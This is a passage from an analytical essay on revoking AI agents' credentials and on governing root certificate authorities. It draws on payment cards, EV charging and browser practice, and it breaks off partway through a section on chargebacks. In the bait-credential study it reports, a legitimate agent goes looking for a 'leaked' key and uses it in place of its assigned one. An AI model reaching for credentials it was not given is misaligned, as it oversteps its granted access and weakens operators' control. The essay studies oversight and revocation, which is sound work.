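| Online check | Seconds, if the merchant asks every time | Which agent is at which merchant, and when | The merchant gets no answer |
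| Stapled proof | Until the last good statement expires | That the agent is active, but not where | The agent can use its last statement until it expires |
| Short lifetime | Until the credential expires | That the agent is active, but not where | Agents stop working as their credentials run out |

A thief who has copied a key and certificate can also present the last stapled proof issued before the certificate was revoked. He can do this until the proof expires, so its lifetime matters as much as a token's.

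*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives rough revocation delays of hours to days for certificate lists and online certificate checks, 15 to 60 minutes for OAuth tokens, and seconds to minutes for a newer kind of status list that uses one bit per credential. The OAuth figure is the usual lifetime of a token, so a shop that checked every order with the authorization server would learn of a revocation much sooner.

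*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares online checks with five-minute tokens for a group of travel-booking agents. It finds the extra network request acceptable in most cases because it allows authority to be withdrawn at short notice. Five-minute tokens also add delay, since agents must keep renewing them, and the delay grows with the depth of the delegation chain. If each agent gets its token from the one above it and every new token lasts five minutes, a sub-agent could renew just before its parent's token expired and keep working for another five minutes. Its own sub-agent could then do the same. A rule that no token may outlast its parent's would prevent this, much as a payment card must not outlast its issuer's certificate.

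### When no answer comes

A merchant that asks for a certificate's status may get no reply. If it then accepts the certificate by default, it loses no sales during an outage, but a thief who blocks the status request can keep using a withdrawn certificate. Blocking the request is easy if it crosses a network the thief controls. Basin and colleagues exploited the same weakness in their PIN bypass, getting around the certificate check by making it fail.

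If the merchant refuses by default, the thief gains nothing by blocking the request, but honest agents can't buy anything during an outage. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, long enough for an agent making four purchases a minute to miss about 170. Refusing by default also gives attackers who want to halt the merchant's sales a second target.

When credentials are short-lived, agents lose access by default if the renewal service fails, even if nobody chose that behavior. Every five-minute token expires within five minutes of the failure, whereas the operator of an agent with a 24-hour credential may have most of a day to repair the fault.

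It seems sensible for a merchant to require a more recent status answer when it could lose more. The ticket shop could accept an answer from the past hour when an agent only wants to see the seating plan, but require a current one before it takes an order.

Deochake's own design denies access by default but needs no status service. Every ten seconds, a parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, that contains the current time. To identify itself, a sub-agent must present its own signature and a recent heartbeat, and the merchant checks both using the parent's public key and a clock. When the operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop, and with the recommended settings every sub-agent loses access within 40 seconds.

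In tests with agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, the heartbeats made tool calls take 0.71% longer. Access ended within the predicted time for 49 agents on four levels. The design assumes that the merchant already has the parent's public key, which our ticket shop might not. It also fails if a thief gets the parent's heartbeat key and signs heartbeats himself. Merchants would then have to learn of the theft over the network, as with any other stolen key.

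### Counting the damage

The harm from a stolen credential depends on how quickly someone notices the theft as well as on how quickly the withdrawal takes effect. If the thief can renew the credential until someone notices, the number of unwanted purchases is at most

N = r × (D + min(L, S)) + Q

Here *r* is the number of purchases a minute and *D* is the time to detection in minutes. *L* is the credential's remaining lifetime at detection, and *S* is the time from then until merchants learn that it has been withdrawn. Only the shorter of *L* and *S* counts, because the credential stops working at whichever comes first. *Q* is the number of purchases already under way, for example in a queue.

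For an agent that makes four purchases a minute, the part after detection works out as follows, leaving out *Q*:

| Credential | Longest delay after detection | Further purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Valid for 24 hours, no status check | 24 hours | 5,760 |
| Valid for 24 hours, merchant gets a new list every hour | 1 hour | 240 |
| Valid for 5 minutes, no status check | 5 minutes | 20 |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 3 |

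Detecting a theft quickly can matter more than shortening a credential's lifetime. Kolhe (2026) reports in *AI Security* that the Drift token theft lasted ten days. An agent making four purchases a minute would make 57,600 in that time. If its credential then stayed valid for another 24 hours, the total would reach 63,360. A five-minute token would reduce that to 57,620, or by about 9%.

But a thief who has copied a single five-minute token and can't renew it can make at most 20 purchases, even if nobody ever notices. Short lifetimes therefore work best when the means of renewal, such as a private key, is somewhere the thief can't reach.

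Automatic detection can shorten *D*. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested bait credentials, which are fake keys left where an attacker is likely to find them. Three attacking agents lost access when they first used the bait, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving it, and the system refused their 58 later requests. But in another test, a legitimate agent that had the correct key in its instructions went looking, used the "leaked" key instead and also lost access. Three captures are too few to estimate a success rate, and the false alarm suggests that an AI agent may take bait that an ordinary program would ignore.

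Another way to limit the damage is to count operations instead of minutes. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares the two in a simulation of agents that perform 100 operations per time step:

| Method | Limit on operations after withdrawal | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Credential that lasts 60 steps | Rate × lifetime | 6,000 |
| Regular status checks | Rate × (network delay + time between checks) | 2,400 |
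| Immediate notice to every agent, with a 5-step delay | Rate × network delay | 500 |
| Credential that works 50 times | 50 | 50 |

Each method gave the same result in all ten of its runs. The simulation makes the same assumptions as the formulas, so it mainly confirms the arithmetic. A limit on operations holds however fast the agent is, but for a slow agent a time limit may be stricter. Our ticket buyer would need more than twelve minutes to use a credential 50 times, so a five-minute token would stop it sooner. A credential could include both limits. The operation limit applies to each credential separately, so a thief with ten credentials could perform 500 operations.

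### Practice in cards, charging and on the web

Issuing banks revoke a payment card mainly by refusing its transactions online. They do not need to tell millions of shops that the card is blocked, so *S* in the formula is close to zero except for offline payments.

Charging relies more on certificates, and its status checks have gaps. ISO 15118-2 requires stapled proofs for the intermediate authorities but not for the charger's own certificate, which is why a stolen one is so useful. Driessen and Klapwijk found that the standard doesn't provide for stapled proofs for cross-certificates either. If root A withdrew its approval of root B, a car that relied on stapled proofs could keep accepting B's chargers until the cross-certificate expired. Revocation lists can fill some of these gaps, and Tesla publishes them for its charging certificates, but a list only helps cars that receive it.

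The web is moving away from online checks and towards short certificate lifetimes. Browsers have generally accepted a certificate when the status service didn't answer, so the check gave little protection against an attacker who could block it. The check also revealed to the certificate authority which website someone at a particular network address was visiting. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, shut down its online status service in August 2025, mainly for privacy reasons, and now publishes lists of revoked certificates. Browser makers can collect such lists and send them to users in compressed form.

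The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities set common rules, is also cutting the maximum lifetime of website certificates. The limit fell from 398 to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Even 47 days would be far too long if expiry were the only protection against a stolen agent key, because a thief making four purchases a minute could make 270,720 in that time.

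### Replacing a root key

None of these methods works well for a root, because no higher authority can sign a statement that the root's own key is bad. Relying parties have to remove it from their devices. In planned replacements, the old and new keys overlap:

1. The root authority creates a new key and publishes it through the same reliable route as the old one.
2. Relying parties install the new key alongside the old.
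3. Once enough devices have it, the authority starts signing certificates with the new key.
4. When the last certificate under the old key has expired, relying parties delete the old key.

Card schemes give each root key an expiry date and set a deadline for removing it from terminals. In electric-vehicle charging, Driessen and Klapwijk expect about five years between one root certificate and the next. Carmakers might store both the old and the new certificate for each root authority. Having two generations at once makes cross-certification harder, because each generation needs its own cross-certificates. Five root authorities with one key each need 20 cross-certificates, but with two keys each they need 90. A trust list would need only five more entries.

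Participants also need to be able to verify a trust list after its manager changes keys. Driessen and Klapwijk suggest that the manager put its new certificate on the list and sign it with the old key, so that anyone who trusts the old key can verify the new one. This works for a planned change. If a thief has the old key, he can sign a replacement certificate of his own, so participants need another way to get the manager's genuine certificate.

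A schedule for replacing keys depends on a forecast of how long each key will be safe. "RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260" (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reported that two RSA challenge numbers, of 260 and 270 digits (862 and 896 bits), had been factored within about two weeks. With the number field sieve, the best general method known for ordinary computers, factoring a number as long as Visa's retired 1408-bit root key takes roughly 200,000 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. The records are therefore no emergency for card payments. But a better method could invalidate that estimate, and a card scheme would then have to replace its root keys much faster than planned.

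Tesla's charging root certificate is valid until August 2063. It uses an elliptic-curve key, so the factoring records don't affect it directly, though a large quantum computer could break it. A long lifetime suits cars, which are hard to update, but the end date then gives no real protection if someone steals or breaks the key. Agent authorities have much less reason to use certificates that last for decades, because merchants can replace root certificates quickly.

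### Stopping work that has already begun

Revoking an agent's credentials doesn't necessarily stop the work the agent has started. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can carry on after its parent has changed plans, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown.

The usual tools for building agents give few guarantees that work will stop when an operator cancels it. *Airlock* (2026) compares several of them. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents give each other tasks, an operator can ask to cancel one task at a time, but the request may fail. Under the Model Context Protocol, the recipient may ignore a cancellation and "is not obligated to actually stop the work". OpenAI's software for building agents can interrupt some tools at their next pause but doesn't stop others. This is partly unavoidable, because a company can't cancel a payment that another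 company has already completed.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an operator can be misled into thinking a cancelled task has stopped. Suppose the ticket-buying agent has reserved two seats and queued a message telling a payment service to buy them. The user cancels the errand at noon. The operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees the program end. At 12:05, the payment service reads the message and buys the tickets.

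Their method combines a "cut", which retires the original permission, with a "fence" at every service that could still act on it:

1. A central ledger marks the permission for this errand as retired, so nobody can issue new tokens under it. It also fixes the list of services involved and of messages already sent.
2. Each service installs a fence. From then on it rejects any action that depends on the retired permission, including actions already in its queue.
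3. Each service reports what it accepted before the fence and what is still open.
4. A coordinator matches every message sent against a record that the recipient accepted it, rejected it or let it expire.
5. The coordinator declares the errand stopped only if everything is accounted for. Otherwise it reports that work is still active, or that it can't tell.

Zhu and Wang tested this with 17 cases on a local system. In the most useful comparison, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the operator stepped in:

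| What the operator did | Cases | The scheduled action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Went ahead in both |
| Cut the permission but installed no fence | 1 | Went ahead |
| Cut the permission and installed a fence | 2 | Failed in both |
| The same, followed by a restart or a request from an outdated process | 2 | Failed in both |

All 17 cases ended as expected, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified. The tests show convincingly that the fence, not the cancellation, stopped the action. Every service was simulated, so the tests don't show that real companies could run the method together. If a payment company offered no way to block queued orders or ask about them, the result would be "can't tell". The ticket merchant, which has never dealt with this operator before, might well be in that position.

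### Delivered but not enforced

A withdrawal can also fail after a company receives it, if it doesn't reach the systems that enforce it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies tool gateways, servers that check an agent's permission before passing its request to a tool. Gateways often keep a copy of the permission to avoid fetching it for every request, and that copy can be out of date.

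The study divides a revocation into six stages. The issuer records it, queues a message about it and receives an acknowledgement. The recipient then stores the message, and every gateway starts to refuse the agent. Finally, an independent check confirms that no forbidden action took place during a set period. Many systems would report success as soon as the issuer receives the acknowledgement.

To test the gap, Liu and colleagues set up 16 cloud servers with eight gateways and two message receivers, each responsible for four gateways. They blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. The receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways never received it. Of 225 attempted calls, 112 went through and changed a file or a database. The result was identical in all 30 rounds, and again in a second set of 30 on newly built servers. Once the researchers restored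 the connection, the gateways refused every call.

The experiment shows that an agent can keep full access even after its revocation has been acknowledged and stored. The share of nearly 50% follows from the set-up, in which the cut-off gateways handled 112 of the 225 calls, and does not measure how often this happens in practice.

The researchers also tried this with live agents that could choose their next step. They used GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and ran ten tasks twice under each condition:

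| Condition | Calls after the revocation | Calls allowed | Changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateways received the revocation | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Some gateways didn't receive it | 344 | 344 | 145 |

The agents made far fewer calls when the gateways refused them, probably because many gave up or had nothing left to try. The agents completed only 4 of 60 task runs, including those without any revocation, so these call counts may not apply to more capable agents.

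An operator that withdraws a token used at a ticket shop should ask for confirmation from the servers that accept orders, not just from the one that receives messages. It could also send a harmless test request with the withdrawn token to see whether the shop refuses it, but this would test only the servers the operator knows about.

### Withdrawing one branch

Agents that share sub-agents raise a different problem. Suppose a user has asked a concert agent for tickets and a travel agent for a train journey. Both use the same price-comparison agent, which uses a currency agent run by another company. The user then cancels the request for concert tickets.

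If the software withdraws authority from every agent below the concert agent, the train journey fails as well. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) calls this over-revocation. The opposite error occurs when the price-comparison agent has no other source of authority, but the software can see only its own company's agents. The software then stops the price-comparison agent but misses the currency agent.

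VERA withdraws a single delegation instead of a whole agent. Let *G* be the network of all delegations, and reach(*G*) the agents that can trace an unbroken chain back to the user. If someone withdraws delegation *e*, the agents that should lose authority are

T = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

The backslash means "except those in". An agent loses its authority only if every chain back to the user passed through *e*. In the example, no agent below the concert agent loses its authority, because the price-comparison agent still has a chain back to the user through the travel agent.

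Calculating the effect of each withdrawal separately can miss agents that should lose their authority. If the user cancels both errands together, each calculation removes only one of the price-comparison agent's two delegations and so leaves the agent active. The software has to remove both delegations before recalculating. In nearly 40,000 random cases with several withdrawals, combining separate results missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

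Liu and colleagues recorded 500 runs of 25 workflows and inputs in LangGraph, a framework for building groups of agents, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals:

| Method | Correct results | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | None in this test |
| Stop every agent further down | 35.7% | Stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases where it still had another source of authority |
| Stop only agents in the same company's records | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed a company boundary |

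VERA was expected to score perfectly because its own rule defined the correct result. The other methods' errors are more informative, but their frequency elsewhere would depend on how many agents are shared. In these workflows, which the researchers designed, 13 of the 25 combinations included an agent with more than one source of authority.

A merchant can verify the result without asking a central service if it has the companies' public keys and a signed list of all the agents involved. Checking the proof took about half a second for a network of 2,000 agents, and this happens once for each withdrawal, not for each purchase. However, VERA doesn't deliver the withdrawal to the merchant. It also assumes that any one valid chain is enough, so a company that requires two managers to approve every purchase needs a different rule.

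The surviving price-comparison agent may keep working on the train journey, but it mustn't use the travel agent's authority to finish the concert order. VERA therefore has to apply its rule to each kind of permission separately. Zhu and Wang go further and require a new authorization decision before any unfinished job can continue under another permission, and the job must stay unchanged.

### What revocation can't undo

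Zhu and Wang say their method only prevents new actions. It doesn't reverse a payment that a service accepted before the fence, make anyone forget information they have read, or undo a physical event. After the Drift theft, for example, revoking the tokens cut off the intruder's access to Salesforce but didn't recover the copied records. The affected companies also had to change any passwords in those records.

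Sellers can make some purchases easier to reverse. A ticket shop could hold each order from an agent for ten minutes before charging the card and issuing the tickets. If an operator discovered a theft, the shop could cancel everything still on hold, which at four purchases a minute would be up to 40 orders. The hold would tie up seats that other customers might want, and it wouldn't suit a sale that is over in two minutes. An email or file addressed to a stranger can also wait in an outbox, but once it has gone, the sender can only ask the recipient to delete it.

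## Who runs the root authorities

A ticket shop that installs a root key will accept the certificate of every agent whose chain leads back to that key. Whoever runs the root therefore has a say in which agents the shop deals with. Driessen and Klapwijk separate owning a root, which means holding its private key, from operating it, which means doing the technical work of issuing certificates. Governing it is a third job, which may fall to the same company or to a different one. A root's governor can:

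- admit banks, companies or other authorities, or turn them away
- set the rules, such as what an authority must check before it signs
- audit participants to see whether they follow the rules
- charge fees
- suspend a participant until it has fixed a fault
- expel a participant for good

A governor can misuse any one of these powers while using the others fairly. It might charge everyone the same low fee but still exclude a competitor by finding fault with the competitor's audit.

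### Who holds these powers now

| Model | Who admits and expels | Who sets the rules | Who sets the prices | What limits the governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card scheme (Visa, Mastercard) | The scheme | The scheme, using EMVCo's shared specifications | The scheme | Contracts, regulators and rival schemes |
| Commercial root (Hubject) | Hubject | Hubject | Hubject | Carmakers can leave its key out of their cars |
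| Association's root (CharIN, 2022 to 2024) | CharIN | CharIN and its project members | CharIN | The members |
| Manufacturer's root (Tesla) | A group at Tesla | The same group | Tesla, by private contract | A yearly audit, and other companies' freedom to refuse the key |
| Trust list (SAE EVPKI) | The list's policy authority | The consortium | Each root | The members |
| Web browsers | Each browser maker | Browser makers, partly together with the authorities | Each authority | Public criticism and rival browsers |

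Card schemes have the most complete set of powers because they control payments as well as certificates. EMVCo writes specifications for its six owners but can't admit a bank to Visa or expel one from it.

In European charging, Hubject comes closest to that position. BMW, Bosch, Daimler, Siemens and the energy companies EnBW and RWE founded it in 2012, so some of its founders compete with companies that need its certificates. Hubject describes its root as the central trust anchor for carmakers such as Volkswagen, Ford and Hyundai. It also runs a billing network that, by its count, connects more than 1.1 million charging points and 3,500 companies. Carmakers choose which roots their cars trust, and Driessen and Klapwijk point out that most charge-point operators are too small to negotiate. None of this shows that Hubject has treated anyone unfairly, but an operator that dislikes its terms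 can't simply switch to another root if the cars at its chargers trust only Hubject's.

The industry association CharIN (2022) launched a root in November 2022 as a neutral alternative. CharIN owned it, Irdeto and UL Solutions operated it, and a consultancy helped to manage it. Sixteen months later, Irdeto (2024) announced that it was taking over. CharIN has since transferred the root completely, explaining that the project had achieved its aims and that a specialised company could offer further services. Irdeto promised its customers a place on the governing body, which gives them a say in the rules, but a company that Irdeto refused as a customer would have none. An EU expert group adopted CharIN's rules as the basis for its own, so the rules have outlasted CharIN's ownership of the root. An industry association may be better suited to writing rules than to running a service.

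Tesla (2025) gives most of the powers to an internal group that approves the rules and every new authority under the root. An independent assessor must audit the system at least once a year, but Tesla doesn't have to publish the results. Fees depend on separate contracts, so a charging company can't tell from the policy whether a competitor pays less. The group may end the policy "for any reason and without notice", and the policy has no procedure for disputes. These terms are understandable for a system that mainly connects Tesla's cars with Tesla's chargers, but a rival that depended on the root would want better ones.

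SAE EVPKI is a consortium that manages a trust list for charging roots. Its parent, SAE ITC, is an affiliate of SAE International, an engineering standards body. On 26 November 2025, SAE ITC (2025) announced a production list with six roots, run by DigiCert, Hubject, Irdeto, ISS, General Motors and Tesla. Despite its name, the list was for quality tests. The Joint Office of Energy and Transportation (2024), a US government office, had reported that the system was expected to be working in 2025, but the policy authority planned to move roots to an operational list by the end of March 2026. *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in EV Charging*, a talk given in May 2026 by a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories (Rodine, 2026), describes a process through which any authority can qualify. The slides mention no live charging under the list, so it is unclear whether the consortium met the March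 deadline. Rodine also advises charging networks to make sure that the roots serve their interests, or perhaps to create their own.

DigiCert, one of the listed companies, helped write the entry requirements. McAllister (2025) says on DigiCert's blog that the company and its partner Eonti co-drafted the original certificate policy and led the launch of the production environment in May 2025. DigiCert (2026) then issued a policy for its own charging certificates under those rules. Few organisations have the necessary expertise, so some overlap between the companies that write the rules and those that run the roots is hard to avoid. That overlap is still a good reason to have someone other than the root companies decide who gets onto the list.

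### What European companies wanted

The European Commission asked the consultancy PwC how to govern the root authorities for electric-vehicle charging. PwC's *Support study on the development of a governance framework for the PKI* (2023) drew on 26 interviews and found agreement on having several roots under common regulation. The companies interviewed expected competition to improve service and lower prices, and they thought having several roots would make the system more resilient to a failure. Most preferred a trust list to other ways of connecting the roots.

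The interviews centred on organisations with their own certificate projects, so their preference for a market with room for several projects is unsurprising. Their view on governance is more informative. They wanted the Commission, as a central public authority, to set the criteria for roots, check that each root met them and distribute the list of those that did. Companies and public bodies would share the daily work of issuing certificates.

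The model was the EU's trust list for connected vehicles, which warn each other and the roadside of hazards by radio. The European Commission's *CPOC Protocol Release1* names a separate policy authority, trust list manager and point of contact for the roots. Dividing the work makes it harder for one official or company to add a bad root to the list unnoticed.

Driessen and Klapwijk had proposed more specific limits a year earlier. An independent body such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would accredit the roots. A root could impose only reasonable security requirements on the authorities below it, and would have to publish them and accept an independent auditor's finding that an applicant met them. It could not refuse an applicant for commercial reasons. ChargeUp Europe's *One Step Closer to an Open and Interoperable EU PKI Ecosystem* also calls for EU regulation, so that carmakers'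 own charging contracts compete with others on equal terms.

PwC expected the legal act by early 2024 and the list in January 2025, but according to Hubject, a working group was still settling the requirements in June 2026. Public governance may be fairer than commercial governance, but the delay helps whichever root already dominates the market.

### How browsers remove a root

Browser makers have the most experience removing roots. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which web authorities their software trusts. They require regular outside audits and don't charge authorities to be listed. If a browser drops a root, its users see a warning at every site that depends on that root. Three removals went very differently.

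An intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in June 2011. He issued at least 531 false certificates, including one in July that worked for any Google site. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month and revoked some of the certificates, but it didn't warn browser makers or the public. At the end of August, a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in record of Google's real keys. Within days, about seven weeks after the intruder had created the Google certificate, the main browser makers began to remove DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities. Investigators found signs of the Google certificate's use from around 300,000 network addresses, almost all in Iran, where someone was probably reading people's email. Many Dutch public services relied on DigiNotar's certificates and had to replace them in a hurry. The company went bankrupt in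 September.

Symantec's failure was poor supervision. In 2015, Google discovered that Symantec staff had issued test certificates for Google's domains without permission. More faulty certificates came to light in January 2017, some of them issued by a partner company in South Korea. That March, Google's Chrome team concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise the issuing of at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated and put the number of faulty certificates at 127. By Google's count, Symantec had issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015, so rejecting them all at once would have broken a large part of the web. Chrome rejected the older certificates from April 2018 and the rest from October, 19 months after Google first proposed to act. No public evidence shows that attackers used the faulty certificates. The burden fell mostly on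 website owners, who had to replace working certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

Entrust lost its place in 2024 after repeatedly breaking the rules and failing to make the improvements it had promised. That spring, for example, it left a required entry out of about 26,000 certificates and didn't revoke them by the deadline because revoking them would have disrupted its customers. In June, Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates, and the change took effect in November. Mozilla and Apple took similar steps. Older certificates continued to work until they expired. No attack on users is known, so the harm fell mainly on customers, who needed a new supplier, and on Entrust, which sold its public certificate business to a competitor.

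Regular audits hadn't prevented any of these failures. Browser makers could act because they controlled the software that checked the certificates and didn't depend on certificate sales. They aren't entirely neutral, though, because Google also runs a certificate authority that competes with the companies it evaluates for Chrome.

Browser makers choose which root authorities their browsers trust, but no equivalent company chooses the roots that online shops use to check agents. Most small shops will probably use whatever roots come with their shop software or security service, so the companies that supply these will choose the default list. Someone should ask them to publish their criteria before the list becomes hard to change.

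### Certificate Transparency

The DigiNotar certificate went unnoticed for weeks partly because Google had no way of knowing it existed. Certificate Transparency, which Google's engineers designed in response to such cases, makes authorities put their certificates on public record:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry soon, usually within 24 hours.
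3. The authority includes the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that doesn't have timestamps from enough recognised logs.
5. The owner of a website, or a monitoring service, searches the logs for certificates that the owner never requested.

A dishonest log might try to delete an entry later. To expose this, the log combines all its entries into a single number. With four certificates whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, it computes

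top = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

and signs the result. Changing or deleting any certificate changes the top hash. To prove that the first certificate is in the log, the log only has to supply h₂ and H(h₃, h₄), from which anyone can recompute the top. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30. Monitors also compare the top hashes they receive, in case a log shows different records to different people.

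The logs also prevent an authority from backdating a certificate. Chrome used the logs' timestamps to tell old Entrust certificates from new ones, so Entrust couldn't have avoided the November cut-off by putting an October date on a new certificate.

Certificate Transparency doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and it can't reveal that someone has copied a genuine certificate's key. It also works only if somebody checks its public logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used Cloudflare service. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until September 2025. Microsoft's software trusted Fina at the time, while Chrome and Firefox didn't.

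An agent operator could use the same method to find certificates that an authority had wrongly issued in its name. But logging every agent's certificates would be excessive. An operator running 1,000 copies of an agent with one-hour certificates would add 24,000 entries a day, and competitors could see from the log how its business was doing. It would be better to log the certificates of the operators' own authorities but not those of individual copies.

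### Candidates for agents

Payment networks could most easily start running a root authority. Visa and Mastercard already register agents, and GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) reports that both have handled agents' payments in production since December 2025. They also have contracts with banks and can discipline those that break the rules. This is probably enough for the ticket shop to take an order, but it is less useful for an agent that pays by bank transfer or only searches a library catalogue. A network might also be tempted to favour agents that send their payments through it. GLEIF raises the wider risk that businesses become locked in to one platform.

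The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) offers an alternative. It manages a worldwide system of company identification codes, which financial regulators use to see who is trading with whom. In the digital version, approved issuers check a company and give it a signed credential that can be traced back to GLEIF. The company can then issue credentials to its representatives. The working paper discusses adding a credential for agents, which would link an agent to its company and state what the agent may do.

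This would tell the shop who is responsible for an unfamiliar agent. Public authorities from many countries oversee GLEIF, which makes it harder for a single company or government to control. But many small firms have none of its codes, and private individuals generally can't get one. GLEIF also acknowledges that agents may exist only briefly, so a system that needs a third party to issue a credential at every step may be too slow. Letting operators issue credentials to their own agents would solve this. GLEIF has an interest in the outcome, since agents would give its codes a new use.

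Another option is to build authorities specifically for agents. *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an offline root that certifies an authority at each company. These authorities issue certificates to agents, normally for one hour. Each certificate includes a trust score from 0 to 100, which falls over time unless the agent behaves well. If an agent started with 70 points and lost five an hour, a shop that requires at least 60 would reject it after just over two hours unless it received a new score.

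Whoever governs the root could also shut out an agent by lowering its score, without formally expelling it. The certificate doesn't have to name the scoring method, so a shop might not know why one agent has 55 points and another 65. The draft was an individual submission to the IETF, and this version expired in October 2026. Its design would work in much the same way under a standards body, a cloud company or a government, so it leaves open the hardest question, which is who should run the root.

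Shops still need a trust list when operators use decentralised identifiers. An operator creates its own identifier and publishes the matching public key, for instance on its website or on a shared ledger, without needing a root's approval. A fraudster can do the same, so the shop needs a statement from an issuer it trusts that the identifier belongs to a real company, and it has to choose which issuers to accept. Decentralised identifiers do make it easier to change issuers, because the operator can keep its identifier when it gets a new credential.

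Governments could run the list. They already register companies and issue passports, and some are building similar systems for digital driving licences. Austroads' *Verified Issuer Certificate Authority List (VICAL)* (2025), from the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, includes issuers from Alaska to the Netherlands in one signed file. A bar in Sydney could use such a list to check an Alaskan visitor's licence without finding Alaska's key itself. For agents, a government list could cover companies that no card network has registered.

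Governments may also misuse a root. In 2019, Kazakhstan told people to install a government root certificate that allowed the authorities to read their encrypted web traffic. Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked it in their browsers. A government root for agents would be safer if it could identify only companies registered in its own country.

The shop could rely on different candidates for different purposes, such as a card network when an agent pays and company credentials when it needs to know who operates the agent. An operator that lost its place in one network then needn't be shut out of the whole web.

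### One root or many

A single root is the simplest arrangement for agents, as it is for cars. Every operator passes the same checks, and if a fraudster gets a certificate, it is clear whose checks failed. With several roots, an operator that fails one root's checks can apply to another with looser ones. Competition may even favor looser checks, because operators pay for the certificates while shops and users suffer the losses from bad ones.

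Card payments have several roots, so they don't show that a single root works. A terminal holds keys for each scheme it accepts, so a bank can leave Visa for Mastercard. A trust list can set minimum checks for all its roots, which limits how far they can compete by being lenient. Knowing which authority is to blame doesn't help much if nobody can replace it. Google could remove Symantec because website owners had other authorities to go to. If Symantec had been the only one, removing it would have cut people off from every encrypted website.

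The freedom to leave one root authority for another is the strongest reason to have several. If a large agent operator ran the only root, it could delay a rival's application for months, citing problems with the paperwork. With six roots, the rival could apply to another.

Defenders of a single root can reply that a regulator could supervise it, as regulators supervise electricity grids, and that six roots offer little choice if most shops install only one. To prevent that, shops or their software suppliers would have to accept every root on a common list, which would give the list's manager a monopoly too. The objection is fair, but the manager's monopoly is less dangerous because a manager that sells no certificates and runs no agents gains little by keeping a competent root out.

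Security gives a more mixed answer. A short outage at a root matters little, because shops already hold its public key and the root's private key is normally offline anyway. A break-in is much worse. Suppose each root has a probability *p* of a break-in like DigiNotar's in any year, and that the risks are independent. With *n* roots, the chance of at least one break-in is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 1% and the roots are equally large, the results are:

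| Roots | Chance of at least one break-in a year | Share of honest agents cut off when shops remove that root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 17% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |

Having more roots makes a break-in more likely but easier to recover from. If every root can vouch for every agent, an intruder can do the same damage however many roots there are. DigiNotar was a small company, yet browsers accepted a fraudulent Google certificate issued from its systems. Shops can reduce this risk by limiting each root to particular operators or countries. A thief with a Dutch root key then couldn't impersonate an American operator, but could still impersonate the operators that the root covers.

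For agents, a few roots on a shared list seems better than either extreme. The list's manager should sell no certificates, publish its reasons for refusing or removing a root, and let an outside body hear appeals. The manager should be able to remove a root immediately if its key is stolen, but give operators several months' notice after a paperwork failure, as the browsers did with Entrust.

Political conflict could still split such a list. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Visa and Mastercard suspended operations in Russia, and cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad. They still worked inside Russia because a national system had taken over domestic payments. Some Western certificate authorities also stopped issuing certificates to Russian websites. Russia created its own web root, which the Russian browser Yandex accepts but Chrome and Firefox don't.

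Supporters of a single root might say that sanctions are supposed to work this way, and that a common authority can enforce them consistently. Other governments will instead want a root that no foreign company can switch off. Having several roots doesn't help them if all are subject to the same country's laws. On the SAE list, DigiCert, General Motors and Tesla are American, and Hubject is German.

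Separate regional lists therefore seem likely for agents too. A ticket shop's server can store all of them, so an agent from Seoul could still buy a ticket in Lisbon. But if one region removed a root that another kept, the shop would have to choose which list to follow for which customers, though in some countries the law would determine the choice.

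## Who pays when an authorised agent gets it wrong

Suppose an agent spends €280 on two tickets for Friday when the user wanted Saturday, and the shop won't take them back. Even if every signature and token was valid, someone has to bear the loss. Card payments rely on rules for allocating such losses as well as on cryptography. A shop accepts a stranger's card partly because it can check the chip and partly because it knows in advance which losses it will have to bear.

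Customers need the same assurance. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a US banking group, says a 1978 law that limited customers' losses gave them the confidence to move from cash and cheques to debit cards. The card networks later promised that cardholders would pay nothing for unauthorised purchases. Merchant fees help fund this promise.

### How a chargeback works

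A chargeback is a forced reversal of a card payment. For the Friday tickets, it would go roughly like this:

1. The user complains to the card's issuer and states a reason, such as "I didn't authorise this".
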